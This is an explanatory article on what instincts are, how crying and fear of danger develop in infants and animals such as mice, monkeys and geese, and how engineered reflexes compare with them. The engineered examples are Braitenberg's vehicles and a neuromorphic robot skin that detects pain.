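# Artificial instincts: whether AI systems can be built to cry or fear danger, and how such responses differ from innate drives

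## What an instinct is

An instinct is a behaviour or motivation that is typical of a species and develops reliably without teaching. Newly hatched chicks peck at grain, squirrels bury nuts, and human babies cry. Engineers have built machines that behave in outwardly similar ways, such as robots that pull back from damage, dolls that cry, and software agents that learn to avoid states in which they have been harmed. "Artificial instinct" is a loose name for all these behaviours. How well the name fits depends on what an instinct consists of, which scientists have disputed for more than a century.

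Charles Darwin gave a working description of instinct in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). According to Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, Darwin's usage had seven features, including that the action needs no experience, that members of a species perform it in the same way, and that the animal does not know its purpose. Later writers disagreed about the definition. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan complained in 1895 that one colleague defined instincts as not yet voluntary, another as no longer voluntary, and a third as never involuntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), by 1921 some psychologists said humans had two instincts and others said they had as many as 110.

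### The parts of an instinct

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, touches the egg with the underside of her beak and draws it home, moving her beak from side to side because the egg tends to roll off course. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology, the study of behaviour as a product of evolution, described this sequence in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). According to Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz*, a teaching text, if Lorenz took the egg away while the goose was reaching for it, she still went through the whole retrieval. But when an egg slipped away from her by accident, she went back to the nest, saw the egg still lying outside and started again. Once the egg has triggered the movement, the movement continues without it, but getting the egg home still depends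 on what the goose sees.

The psychologist William McDougall gave a definition that covers more than movement in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (first published in 1908). He called an instinct an "inherited or innate psycho-physical disposition" and said it had three effects. The creature notices and attends to objects of a certain kind, feels a particular emotional excitement when it perceives them, and acts towards them in a particular way, or at least has an impulse to. McDougall assigned each effect to its own part of the nervous system. He thought experience could greatly alter the receiving and motor parts, so that new things set off an old instinct and new movements serve it, but that the central, emotional part stayed the same for life.

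He admitted that nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so he argued from visible symptoms and from analogy with human experience. Readers who doubt that geese feel anything can still use his scheme if they take "internal state" to mean anything inside the animal, felt or not, that changes how readily it responds. An instinct then has four parts: a trigger, an internal state, an action, and a course of development that establishes the other three.

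The trigger is often much simpler than the thing it evolved to detect. Ethologists call such a trigger a sign stimulus. For the goose, it is an egg-like object outside the nest. For a female stickleback, a small fish, it is the red belly of a male, and seeing red underneath sets off her courtship. A simple trigger works well when the feature and the real thing occur together, but it misfires when one appears without the other.

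The internal state is harder to see. McDougall noted that some instincts can be excited only during a bodily condition such as hunger. Psych Web describes a fly-catching bird that Lorenz kept indoors, which would snap as if at insects in a room that contained none. If the action can appear without its trigger, something inside the bird must be helping to produce it. Tinbergen later described instinct as a built-in motivational system that works rather like a hydraulic mechanism. Critics replied that nothing in animal physiology looked like this, and Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, records that Tinbergen largely conceded the point. Dropping the hydraulic model still left unexplained why the same stimulus can produce different responses at different times.

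McDougall's example of how an instinct develops is a young squirrel that grows up alone in captivity. When it is first given nuts, it eats some and buries others, with all the movements characteristic of its species.

### Reflex, drive, emotion and habit

Everyday speech often confuses instinct with several related concepts. A reflex is a fast, fixed link from a stimulus to a movement that depends little on internal state. For example, a hand jerks back from a hot pan whether the person is hungry or full. The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought instinctive action was only compound reflex action. McDougall disagreed because instincts persist. If something blocks an instinctive action, the animal tries harder, and it stops only when it reaches the goal, a stronger tendency takes over or it is exhausted. The goose shows both kinds of behaviour. She returns for the lost egg, which looks like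 striving, but she also makes the pulling movement when no egg is there, which looks like a reflex, so the difference is probably one of degree.

A drive is an internal state that motivates an animal to pursue certain outcomes without determining how it reaches them. A hungry dog, for example, may hunt or beg at the table. An emotion is a response to something in particular, such as a cat's fear of an approaching dog. It changes the animal's posture and how its heart, lungs and glands work, and it prepares the animal for a class of actions, such as flight or defence, rather than one specific movement.

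A habit is an action that repetition has made automatic, like an experienced driver's gear change. Someone who sees only the finished behaviour can easily mistake it for an instinct. The psychologist William James thought that habits normally grow out of instincts. In 1890 he listed roughly forty human instincts and wrote that most of them "are implanted for the sake of giving rise to habits". On this view, an instinct produces the first performance of an act, reason and learning then reshape it, and a habit takes over as the instinct fades. An adult's avoidance of deep water could have begun as an instinct and now be a habit, in which case it could not be classed as purely instinctive or purely learned.

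### The dispute over "innate"

In its least troublesome sense, "innate" means developing reliably across the normal range of environments. The early ethologists Lorenz and Tinbergen used a stricter definition. They called a behaviour innate if it had a constant form, occurred throughout the species, developed in animals reared alone, and appeared complete in animals that had had no chance to practise it. The last two criteria require an isolation test, also called a deprivation test. For example, a researcher raises a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, then listens to it the following spring. If the bird sang the normal song, the early ethologists counted the song as innate.

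The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953. He argued that every behaviour has a developmental history and every animal develops in some environment, so an isolation test removes only the factors the experimenter thought to remove. The songbird's performance shows that it did not need to hear other birds of its species, but not how its song developed.

Lehrman took one of his examples from the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had studied chick embryos. In Kuo's account, as described in *Innateness as genetic adaptation* (Cofnas, 2017), the beating of the heart forces the embryo's head up and down inside the egg. The movement pushes fluid into the throat, and the embryo swallows. By the time it hatches, the chick has many times combined the head movement and swallowing that it will use to eat grain. Nobody has taught it to peck, and a chick reared alone from hatching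 would pass Lorenz's test, but its pecking would still depend on experience inside the egg. "Unlearned" therefore does not mean "independent of experience". This would hold even if Kuo had the details wrong, because other influences are just as hard to guess. In rats, for instance, how mothers lick their male pups is linked to how those pups perform sexually as adults.

By 1963 Tinbergen had come to call the use of "innate" for behaviours "heuristically harmful", and he agreed that an isolation test can only show which influences did not matter. Lorenz conceded less. In 1965 he accepted that no behaviour as a whole is innate, but applied the word instead to the information that fits a behaviour to its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his idea with calluses. A person who works with her hands grows calluses where her skin rubs, so the information about where to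 thicken the skin comes from the rubbing. An ostrich hatches with calluses already in the right places on its legs, because that information comes from natural selection acting on its ancestors.

An isolation test therefore no longer has to exclude all experience, which is impossible, only the experience that could have supplied the relevant information. A heartbeat in the egg may shape the pecking movement, but it can hardly supply the information that grain is food. Browne adds that if Kuo's account were complete, the usefulness of pecking would be a coincidence.

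Browne's best example in support of Lorenz is a population of sticklebacks on the Olympic Peninsula in which the males have been black for about 8,000 years. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that a female from these streams, when free to choose between a black male and a red-bellied one, chose the red one five times out of six. She could not have learned this preference from the males around her. Inherited information seems the natural explanation, though this is a single population and the term "inherited information" is less clear than it looks. Genes specify the order of amino acids in proteins, but they don't specify a preference for red. Genes are also not the only source of such information. In many reptiles, the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the offspring, so temperature carries information about sex as a chromosome does in mammals. Cofnas defends Lorenz's revised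 account but amends it to include human traditions, which pass useful information down the generations without genes.

Innateness can also be defined by how hard it is to disrupt a trait's development. The biologist C. H. Waddington pictured a developing trait as a ball rolling down a slope lined with valleys. The deeper the valley, the more shaking it takes to send the ball into a different one. He called this buffering canalization, and the philosopher André Ariew, in *Innateness Is Canalization* (1999), proposed that a trait is innate to the degree that its development reaches the same end despite disturbances in the environment. Innateness then comes in degrees, which seems right, but a trait can resist one kind of disturbance and not another. The song of the male brown-headed cowbird is relatively insensitive to the songs of other males, whereas a song sparrow's is highly sensitive to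 them. Yet courtship with females affects the cowbird's song more than it affects the songs of most sparrows. Which bird has the more innate song depends on which influence is considered, and the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery concluded that no single scale of innateness exists.

Griffiths would drop the word "innate". *The Resurrection of Innateness* (Maclaurin, 2002) quotes his advice to state exactly what one means instead: that all healthy individuals have the trait, that it appears early, that it has an evolutionary explanation, or that its development withstands certain changes. Traits often have some of these properties without the others, but people who find one tend to assume the rest. In a questionnaire about birdsong by Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels, scientists were as ready as laypeople to call a trait innate because of a single property, although the sample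 of scientists was fairly small. Maclaurin would keep the word as an umbrella term for traits built into a population by whatever mechanism, much as "electricity" covers many phenomena. Scientists show little sign of giving it up. Cofnas found it in 26 of 29 issues of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* from 2010 to 2014.

Griffiths's advice is easy to follow when comparing animals and machines. We can still use "innate" for traits that develop reliably across normal environments, and specify each time which changes the trait withstands.

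### Rules, rewards and training

A machine's behaviour is a scripted response if its designer specified both the trigger and the action. For example, an engineer may write a rule that makes a small wheeled robot reverse at the top of a staircase when its sensor finds no floor ahead.

Alternatively, the engineer may leave the action unspecified and write a reward function, the rule that scores what happens to a learning agent and so determines what it learns to do. Reaching the charger might add one point and falling downstairs might subtract ten. The robot's policy, its mapping from what it perceives to what it does, may be close to random at first. During training, the robot acts, the reward function scores the result, and a learning program adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring actions more likely. After enough falls, perhaps most of them in simulation, the robot turns away from the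 edge, although nobody wrote a rule about edges. Other systems learn from collections of examples instead of their own trial and error, but a program still adjusts them repeatedly to improve a score.

Generalisation means behaving appropriately in situations that differ from those a system was designed for, trained on or evolved in. A robot's success on wooden stairs does not guarantee that it will stop at the edge of a railway platform.

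A reward function resembles a drive in that it makes some outcomes count for more than others, and a trained policy somewhat resembles James's habits. But a drive such as hunger is a state inside the animal that rises as it goes without food and falls as it eats, while a reward function can be a few fixed lines of code, with nothing inside the robot that varies in the same way.

Lorenz's question about where the information came from applies better to machines, with one addition. Besides ancestry and individual experience, the source can be a designer who already knew that stairs are dangerous. The scripted robot would pass an isolation test, since it stops at the first staircase it meets without having fallen down one. It has a trigger and an action, but it needs no internal state, and nothing in it developed. The trained robot also retreats from the edge, but it acquired that behaviour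 through training. The test for each engineered version of crying or fear is therefore which of the four parts it reproduces: the trigger, the internal state, the action or the development.

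## How crying and fear of danger develop in humans and other animals

A baby cries immediately after birth, before it could have learned that crying brings help. Babies who have just begun to crawl will often go straight over an edge, and most become wary of heights only after some weeks of moving around. Nobody has to teach either response, so both fit the usual definition of an instinct, but fear of heights depends much more on experience.

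### From bodily need to voice

A cry usually starts with a change in the baby's body, such as hunger, cold or pain. Nerves carry signals to the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing. *Ready for action*, an article on how adults' brains respond to infants, reports that the periaqueductal gray, a region in the upper brainstem (the midbrain), is essential to producing vocalisations and that stimulating it elicits them. The vagus nerve controls the muscles that tighten the vocal cords, and cells lower in the brainstem coordinate these muscles with those that force air out of the lungs. Much of the evidence for this pathway comes from other mammals. In *Neural Circuits Underlying Crying and Cry Responding in Mammals*, Newman (2007) wrote that little was known about the structures that produce cries.

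The resulting movement is very regular. *Rhythm perception, production, and synchronization during the perinatal period* gives the classical description of a voiced breath out lasting 0.6 to 1.3 seconds, a pause of about 0.2 seconds, a breath in of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and another short pause before the next cry. Most of this pattern develops before birth. On ultrasound scans, researchers have seen fetuses make silent cry-like movements with the phases in the same order. They saw these movements only after disturbing the fetus with noise and vibration, so the silent cry seems to need a trigger too.

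Some babies born without most of the forebrain, which includes the cerebral cortex, can still cry. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described an infant who could suck, yawn and cry despite having almost no working brain above the midbrain. Bjorn Merker, in *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007), described five children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space normally occupied by the cerebral hemispheres. He spent a week with them and their families, and saw them smile and laugh when pleased and fuss, arch their backs and cry when displeased. Such cases are rare, some of the children have remnants of cortex, and Merker only observed them and did not run an experiment. But the cases are good evidence that a baby can cry without a working cortex, though the cortex may still influence crying in babies who have one.

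A listener can learn more from a newborn's cry about how distressed the baby is than about the cause. *How can cry acoustics associate newborns’ distress levels with neurophysiological and behavioral signals?* describes crying as a graded signal, which varies with the strength and duration of its trigger. Attempts to identify causes by computer have had mixed results. *The significance of an infant's cry*, a review of medical research, lists a system by Yamamoto and colleagues that correctly identified 92.9% of hungry cries but only 40% of sleepy ones and 30% of uncomfortable ones. A program that labeled most cries as hungry would produce a similar pattern, so the high figure doesn't show that hungry cries have a distinct sound.

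Newborns often cry when they hear other newborns crying, a response known as contagious crying. In *Do babies perceive cries as speech?*, Lucarini, de la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues played recorded cries and speech to 70 French newborns. They had to exclude 22 of them for fussing or crying, which they attributed to contagious crying. Researchers disagree about whether this response is an early form of empathy or simply a reaction to an unpleasant sound.

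### How crying changes in the first year

In 1962 the paediatrician T. Berry Brazelton published an analysis of crying records kept by 80 mothers from a private practice in Massachusetts. Crying and fussing increased until the babies were six weeks old, when they averaged 2.75 hours a day, and then declined until twelve weeks, when the records ended. Doctors and parents now know this pattern as the cry curve.

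Later data support the decline in crying better than the peak at six weeks. *Crying in the first 12 months of life* (Vermillet, Tølbøll and colleagues, 2022) combined 57 studies of 7,580 infants in 17 countries. Crying and fussing together averaged 126 minutes a day at five to six weeks, the highest of any age, and fell to 34 minutes at 18 to 22 weeks. The smaller number of studies that reported crying alone showed almost no peak, with averages of 41 minutes a day at one to two weeks, 42 at five to six weeks and 40 at seven to eight weeks. Most of the early rise therefore seems to be in fussing. An earlier review by Wolke and colleagues (2017) also found no statistical evidence of a universal peak at six weeks, but it did find a significant drop after eight to nine weeks.

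Crying times also differ widely between countries. At one to two weeks, babies in India cried and fussed for an average of 13 minutes a day, those in South Korea for 33 and those in Mexico for 41, compared with 76 in Denmark and 148 in Italy. Some of this may come from how researchers collected the data. India and Mexico had only one study each, both based on parent questionnaires, whereas parents in most other countries kept a 24-hour diary. Although babies don't need to learn how to cry, the care they receive probably also affects how much they cry. Vermillet and colleagues mention Zhun/twa mothers in southern Africa, who try to feed their babies before hunger makes them cry, and an experiment in which extra carrying changed the cry curve.

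### Does a newborn cry with an accent?

Experience might also affect how a cry sounds. In the last three months of pregnancy, a fetus can hear and remember melodies, including the melody of its mother's speech. For *Newborns' cry melody is shaped by their native language*, Mampe, Friederici and colleagues (2009) recorded 30 French and 30 German newborns. The French babies tended to cry with a rising pitch and the German babies with a falling one, matching the intonation of the two languages. Newborns lack the control of the tongue and lips needed for speech sounds, but they can alter the melody of a cry with their breath and vocal cords, so imitating melody is at least physically possible.

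According to *How did vocal communication come to dominate human language?*, a review that accepts the finding, later studies found similar effects in other languages. The pitch of cries varied more among newborns whose families spoke Lamnso, a tonal Niger-Congo language, than among German newborns, and the cries of Chinese newborns had more complex melodies.

The main objection is statistical, because each baby has a distinctive cry. Twenty recordings of one French baby whose cries happen to rise are evidence about only one French baby. In *Newborns' Cries are Unique to Individuals (But Not to Language Environment)*, Gustafson, Sanborn and colleagues (2017) compared babies born into Mandarin-speaking and English-speaking surroundings. They found many significant differences between the groups when they treated every cry as a separate piece of evidence, but the differences nearly disappeared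 when they grouped the cries by baby.

This doesn't directly refute the French and German result, because the languages were different, but it does mean that the number of babies matters much more than the number of cries. The original study included 1,254 cries, or about 21 per baby, according to Cognition and Culture's *Can you tell the language of the mother from her baby’s cry?* The newborns were also two to five days old, so they could have picked up some of the melody after birth. In 2026 Lucarini and colleagues, whose own hypothesis draws on the idea of accented cries, still described the evidence as inconclusive. At most, language heard in the womb adjusts the melody of a cry that the baby would produce anyway.

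### Crying on purpose

A much larger change comes later in infancy, when babies begin to cry to get something. Newborns cry because they are hungry or uncomfortable, and show no sign of expecting anyone to come. An older baby may look towards her father, hold out her arms, cry, pause to see whether he is coming and then cry harder. Looking, pausing and adjusting her cry are reasonable evidence of intention, although nobody can observe intention directly.

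Lucarini and colleagues describe how infants' largely reflexive sounds give way to intentionally communicative ones as opportunities for exchange with caregivers grow. Adults, whose own readiness to respond is partly learned, answer a baby's cries with milk or company hundreds of times. This is close to William James's view of how learning builds on instinct. But a two-year-old who can cry to get a biscuit will still cry involuntarily when she falls over.

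### The mouse and the overhead shadow

Fear is easier to study in animals, because researchers can control what the animals have seen. A mouse in the open can detect an approaching hawk in time only by sight. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, tested whether laboratory mice would respond to a simulated version of this danger. They put each mouse in a box 48 centimetres square, with a computer screen covering most of the ceiling and a covered nest in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared directly above the mouse. It grew from 2 degrees of the mouse's field of view, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, to 20 degrees in a quarter of a second. The disc appeared 15 times, with half-second pauses in between.

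Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and the others froze, often until the display ended. Three began to run within a quarter of a second, before the disc reached full size. They did this on their first exposure, so they could not have learned it from earlier discs.

The trigger was quite specific. A disc on a screen beneath the floor had no effect, and no mouse fled within a second when a white disc grew or shrank, or when a disc darkened without changing size. Mice fled quickly when the dark disc overhead grew at 35 degrees per second, responded more slowly when it grew ten times faster, and did not respond when it grew much more slowly. A dark shape expanding overhead is therefore a sign stimulus for the mouse, as a red belly is for a female stickleback.

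Yilmaz and Meister call the response a reflex, but their results suggest that internal state affects it. Their laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the research. The Harvard mice always fled and never froze, while some of the Caltech mice froze. Yilmaz and Meister suspected that different housing had put the animals in different internal states.

In a later experiment, reported in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, 58 male mice that had never seen the display also either ran and then froze or froze at once. The researchers attributed the two patterns to separate circuits. Much of the processing seems to occur in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. According to *The neural circuits of innate fear*, overhead shadows activate it, stimulating it produces defensive behaviour, and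 damage to it impairs defensive reactions. Like crying, these responses rely on evolutionarily old parts of the brain.

Mice's defensive response to a looming disc isn't fully developed when their eyes open, though. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days did not run from the disc. A few froze, so some evidently noticed it. Mice of that age also moved more slowly than older ones, so they may have lacked the ability to run rather than the tendency to flee. None of the mice had seen the disc before the test, which suggests that the response doesn't require experience of hawks. But when the researchers kept some mice in darkness from 21 to 28 days of age, they found that ordinary visual experience influenced how the behaviour developed.

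### One road to the amygdala or many?

Most research on learned fear has focused on the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux trained rats to freeze at a tone by pairing it with an electric shock. Rats with damage to the auditory cortex could still learn this, but rats with damage to the auditory part of the thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex, could not. He concluded that some sound information must go from the thalamus to the amygdala without passing through the cortex.

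In *The Emotional Brain* (1996), LeDoux called this direct route the low road and the route through the cortex the high road. In a rat, a sound takes about 12 milliseconds to reach the amygdala by the low road and almost twice as long by the high road. He illustrated the difference with a hiker who sees a thin, curved shape on the path. The low road carries a crude signal that makes her jump back, and the high road then provides the detail she needs to recognise a stick. A fast but inaccurate route can be worth having because jumping away from a stick does little harm, while failing to jump away from a snake could kill her. Some robot designers have since copied this arrangement.

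Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs challenged the low-road account in *Emotion Processing and the Amygdala* (2010). The best evidence for it came from studies of rats responding to sounds, but popular versions had applied it to human vision. They argued that nobody had shown that a comparable visual shortcut works in humans and other primates. Visual information also travels through the cortex faster than the account implies, because it can skip stages and take several paths at once. They proposed "many roads" instead of two, with the cortex helping to judge a stimulus's importance from an early stage.

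Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues gave the low road some support in *A Fast Pathway for Fear in Human Amygdala* (2016). They recorded from electrodes that surgeons had placed in the brains of people with epilepsy. The amygdala began to respond to fearful faces 74 milliseconds after they appeared, but showed no such early response to neutral or happy faces. That speed suggests a shortcut, but timing alone can't establish which route the signal took. There is strong evidence that rats have a low road for sound, but much weaker evidence that human fear depends mainly on two roads.

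### Defensive reactions and felt fear

In *Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014), LeDoux argued that the circuits that detect threats and control defensive reactions, such as a rat's freezing and racing heart, differ from those that produce conscious fear. He thought a person's awareness of being afraid depends on further processing in the cortex, which interprets the situation and the body's reaction to it. He therefore proposed replacing the term "fear conditioning" with "threat conditioning". He also objected that many people had taken his earlier experiments to show that the amygdala produces the feeling of fear.

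One reason for separating them is that one can occur without the other. People can react physically to threatening pictures shown too briefly to notice, without reporting any fear. The reverse also seems possible. In *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (2013), Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked three women with damage to both amygdalas to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a sensation of suffocation. All three panicked, so an intact amygdala can't be necessary for every kind of felt fear.

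Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington replied in *A Return to the Psychiatric Dark Ages with a Two-System Framework for Fear* (2018) that a single fear system produces both the defensive behaviour and the feeling, and that separating the two gives too much weight to what people report about themselves. The experiments so far don't settle the disagreement, because mice can't report what they feel. Yilmaz and Meister's results show that a mouse can defend itself effectively against an approaching shape, but they don't show whether it is afraid in the sense that a person would mean.

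### Snakes and flowers

Animals seem to inherit a readiness to learn to fear some dangers, rather than the fear itself. Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, but those raised in laboratories usually are not. In *Observational Conditioning of Snake Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1984), Susan Mineka and colleagues let six young laboratory-raised monkeys watch their wild-raised parents react to snakes. Five of the six quickly developed an intense fear of snakes, which they still had three months later.

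Monkeys may not learn to fear everything that frightens another monkey. Michael Cook and Mineka tested this in *Selective Associations in the Observational Conditioning of Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1990) with edited videotapes. One group of monkeys saw another monkey react with fear to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers. A second group saw the reactions reversed. The first group became afraid of snakes but not flowers, while the second became afraid of neither.

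Monkeys learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, and this advantage seems to be specific to fear, which is what psychologists mean by prepared learning. When Cook and Mineka used the same video images in puzzles with food as the reward, the monkeys learned just as quickly whether the image was a snake or a flower. If snakes were simply more noticeable, the monkeys should have learned faster with them in the puzzles too. It is plausible to infer that natural selection produced the advantage, since snakes, unlike flowers, have killed primates for millions of years.

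### Babies at the edge

Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk designed the best-known test of fear of heights, described in *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960). They laid a board across the middle of a large sheet of glass. A patterned cloth lay directly beneath the glass on one side and far below it on the other, so that the second side looked like a drop. They placed 36 babies aged 6 to 14 months on the board, and each baby's mother called from one side and then the other. All 27 babies who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled over the apparent drop.

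Chicks less than a day old also avoided the deep side, so in some species the avoidance needs almost no visual experience. Gibson and Walk couldn't establish this for humans because they could only test babies who were able to crawl, and those babies already had months of experience. Joseph Campos and colleagues instead placed younger babies on the glass and measured their heart rates. Babies about two months old had slower heartbeats on the deep side than on the shallow side. A slower heartbeat usually indicates interest, whereas fear would be expected to speed it up. The babies could evidently tell the two sides apart, but the drop didn't seem to frighten them.

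Babies seem to become wary of heights through experience of moving around. In *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992), Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian reported that babies who had been crawling for 41 days were more likely to avoid the deep side than babies who had been crawling for 11 days, whatever age they had started. Early and late crawlers might still differ in other ways, so for *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013), Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues randomly assigned some babies who couldn't yet crawl to learn to drive a small motorised cart. These babies later showed more wariness of heights than those who hadn't driven one, even though driving had given them no experience of falling. The researchers propose that moving under their own control teaches babies to use the flow of the visual scene to sense their own motion, and that a drop disturbs this sense because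 the surface they were relying on is suddenly far away.

Karen Adolph's *Specificity of Learning* (2000) found that this learning can be narrow. She tested nine-month-old babies at the edge of a gap that she could widen to 90 centimetres, with a toy on the far side and an experimenter ready to catch them. The babies had months of practice at sitting but only a few weeks at crawling. When sitting, they judged well how far they could lean and refused to reach across gaps that were too wide. When they faced the same gaps on their hands and knees, many tried to cross and fell in. They seem to have learned how far they could lean without losing their balance when sitting, and had to work this out again for crawling. A general fear of heights, or even knowing that empty space can't support a body, should have protected them in both postures.

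### What evolution supplies and what experience supplies

A baby's first cry is almost entirely a product of evolution, which provides the bodily triggers, the brainstem circuits and the coordination of breath and voice. Babies have also evolved a readiness to learn from how other people respond. Experience then influences how much a baby cries, and the baby eventually learns to cry for a purpose. Experience may also change the cry's melody, though this is disputed.

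The mouse's response to a looming shadow is the closest of these fears to a complete instinct, because mice inherit the link between such a shape and danger. A mouse that had to learn this from hawks would rarely survive the first attack. Experience of seeing and moving helps the response mature, and living conditions may influence whether a mouse runs or freezes.

Monkeys inherit the fear reaction and a bias about what can trigger it, and they learn to fear snakes by seeing another monkey react to one with alarm. This keeps them from fearing snakes in places that have none, but a monkey that never sees another frightened by a snake may stay unafraid of a real one.

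Of the responses described here, a baby's caution at an edge depends most on experience. Babies inherit the ability to see depth and a strong tendency to start moving, but they have to learn what their own bodies can do. An inherited rule about safe distances would be hard to make accurate, because a baby's size, strength and balance change from month to month. The drawback of relying on learning is that babies can crawl to an edge before they know to stop there, and until they learn, they depend on adults to keep them safe.

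## Scripted reflexes and scripted cries

An engineer can write a machine's response to danger in advance, so the machine doesn't have to learn about edges as a crawling baby does. The simplest way is a threshold rule, which triggers an action when a sensor's signal exceeds a set value. A smoke alarm follows such a rule. The rule works the first time the machine encounters the danger.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. If it is too low, a robot arm jumps back when a sleeve brushes against it, and if it is too high, the arm keeps pressing against something that is damaging it. When harmless and harmful contacts sometimes produce the same reading, no threshold prevents both mistakes, so the designer has to decide which is worse. A hiker who jumps away from a stick comes to almost no harm, but a robot waiter that jumped back from a harmless touch would drop the glasses.

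### Braitenberg's coward

Some scripted responses don't need a threshold. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of increasingly complicated imaginary machines. One of the first has two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. Each sensor controls the wheel on its own side, and the more light it receives, the faster that wheel turns.

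Suppose the sensors give readings from 0 in darkness to 1 in bright light, each wheel's speed in centimetres per second is 20 times the reading from the sensor on its side, and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart. A lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.5. The left wheel runs at 16 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 10. The rate of turn is the difference between the speeds divided by the distance between the wheels, which is 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees, per second. Because the left wheel is faster, the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp.

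| Where the lamp is | Sensor readings (left, right) | Wheel speeds in cm/s (left, right) | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, to the left | 0.8, 0.5 | 16, 10 | Moves fast and turns right |
| Further off, to the left | 0.3, 0.2 | 6, 4 | Slows down and turns right more gently |
| Far behind | 0.05, 0.05 | 1, 1 | Creeps straight on |
| Exactly ahead | 0.8, 0.8 | 16, 16 | Drives into the lamp |

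In practice, the vehicle usually veers off in time even in the last case. If it drifts even slightly to one side, the sensor nearer the lamp speeds up the wheel connected to it, which increases the drift.

Braitenberg wrote that anyone watching would call this vehicle a coward. It is restless near the light, hurries away and calms down in the dark. He then crossed the wires, so that each sensor controlled the opposite wheel. With the lamp in the first position, the left wheel now runs at 10 and the right wheel at 16. The vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. It looks aggressive, although it has the same parts.

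Nothing in either vehicle represents a lamp, a danger or the vehicle itself. Braitenberg concluded that inventing a mechanism that produces a behaviour is much easier than working out the mechanism by watching, and that observers tend to imagine something more complicated than what is there. A machine that looks frightened may therefore have only a very simple mechanism.

A patient observer could find differences between the vehicle and a frightened animal. When something blocks the vehicle, such as a wall, it does not try harder, and its wheels keep turning at the speed set by the light. A mouse under a looming shadow may run or freeze, but the vehicle has only one response and no internal state that could change it. Light also does not harm the vehicle, which avoids lamps only because of how someone connected its wires.

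### A pain pulse that skips the processor

Real machines that withdraw from damage follow the same principle with better sensors. In most robots, touch signals travel to a central processor, which interprets them and instructs the motors. This takes time and a lot of wiring. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* describes an early alternative, which put artificial pain sensors in the skin and used them to trigger an escape reflex in a robot arm.

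Yuyu Gao and colleagues at City University of Hong Kong presented a more elaborate skin in *A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception*, published in PNAS in 2025. "Neuromorphic" means that the circuits imitate the pulses nerve cells use to signal. The technology columnist Knutsson describes four layers, with a protective covering on top, like the outer layer of human skin, and sensors and circuits beneath it that act like nerves.

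When something presses on the skin, a circuit converts the force into voltage pulses. Jacobs explains in *Robots are getting neuromorphic skin that can feel pain* that the frequency of the pulses mainly indicates how strong the pressure is, while their shape, size and duration identify the sensor that sent them. According to *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, the skin can measure pressure in steps of 10 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a paper clip.

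The pain threshold determines where the skin's signal goes. Mint's *Robots that feel pain?* reports that gentle contact sends signals to the central processor, which can use them to handle an object or respond to a person. When the pressure exceeds the threshold, the skin sends a high-voltage pulse directly to the motors and the robot pulls away. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) mentions a response to persistent pressure as well as intense pressure. Prolonged pressure can hurt people too, as when a shoe that felt fine in the shop begins to hurt after an hour's walk.

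The skin detects injury in the opposite way, by the absence of a signal. Knutsson writes that even when nothing is touching the skin, it sends a small pulse every 75 to 150 seconds. If a cut stops the pulse, the robot can locate the damaged part, though detection could take a couple of minutes at that rate. The skin can't heal, but its sections attach with magnets, so the owner can replace a damaged one within seconds.

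Knutsson is too generous in writing that the pain signal appears only when contact is truly dangerous, because the skin senses only pressure. A firm, harmless grip could exceed the threshold, while a razor blade drawn lightly across the skin might not, and the skin can't detect heat or corrosive chemicals. Its developers still want it to recognise several touches at once without confusing them.

### Where the threshold comes from

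According to Jacobs, Gao's team set the pain threshold by comparing the sensor readings with pressures that people usually find painful. This makes the reflex look human, but a robot's casing may withstand far more pressure than a fingertip, and some of the robot's other parts may withstand less.

Other designers have chosen the threshold differently. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* describes a sensor for artificial limbs whose "pain" begins at a pressure of 12.8 kilopascals, when the current in the sensor exceeds 3.5 microamps. Its designers picked that current because it is where the material begins to keep a brief trace of what has pressed on it. Natural selection tends to remove animals whose thresholds suit their bodies badly, whereas the designers of these machines set the thresholds themselves, basing one on human bodies and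 the other on the properties of a material.

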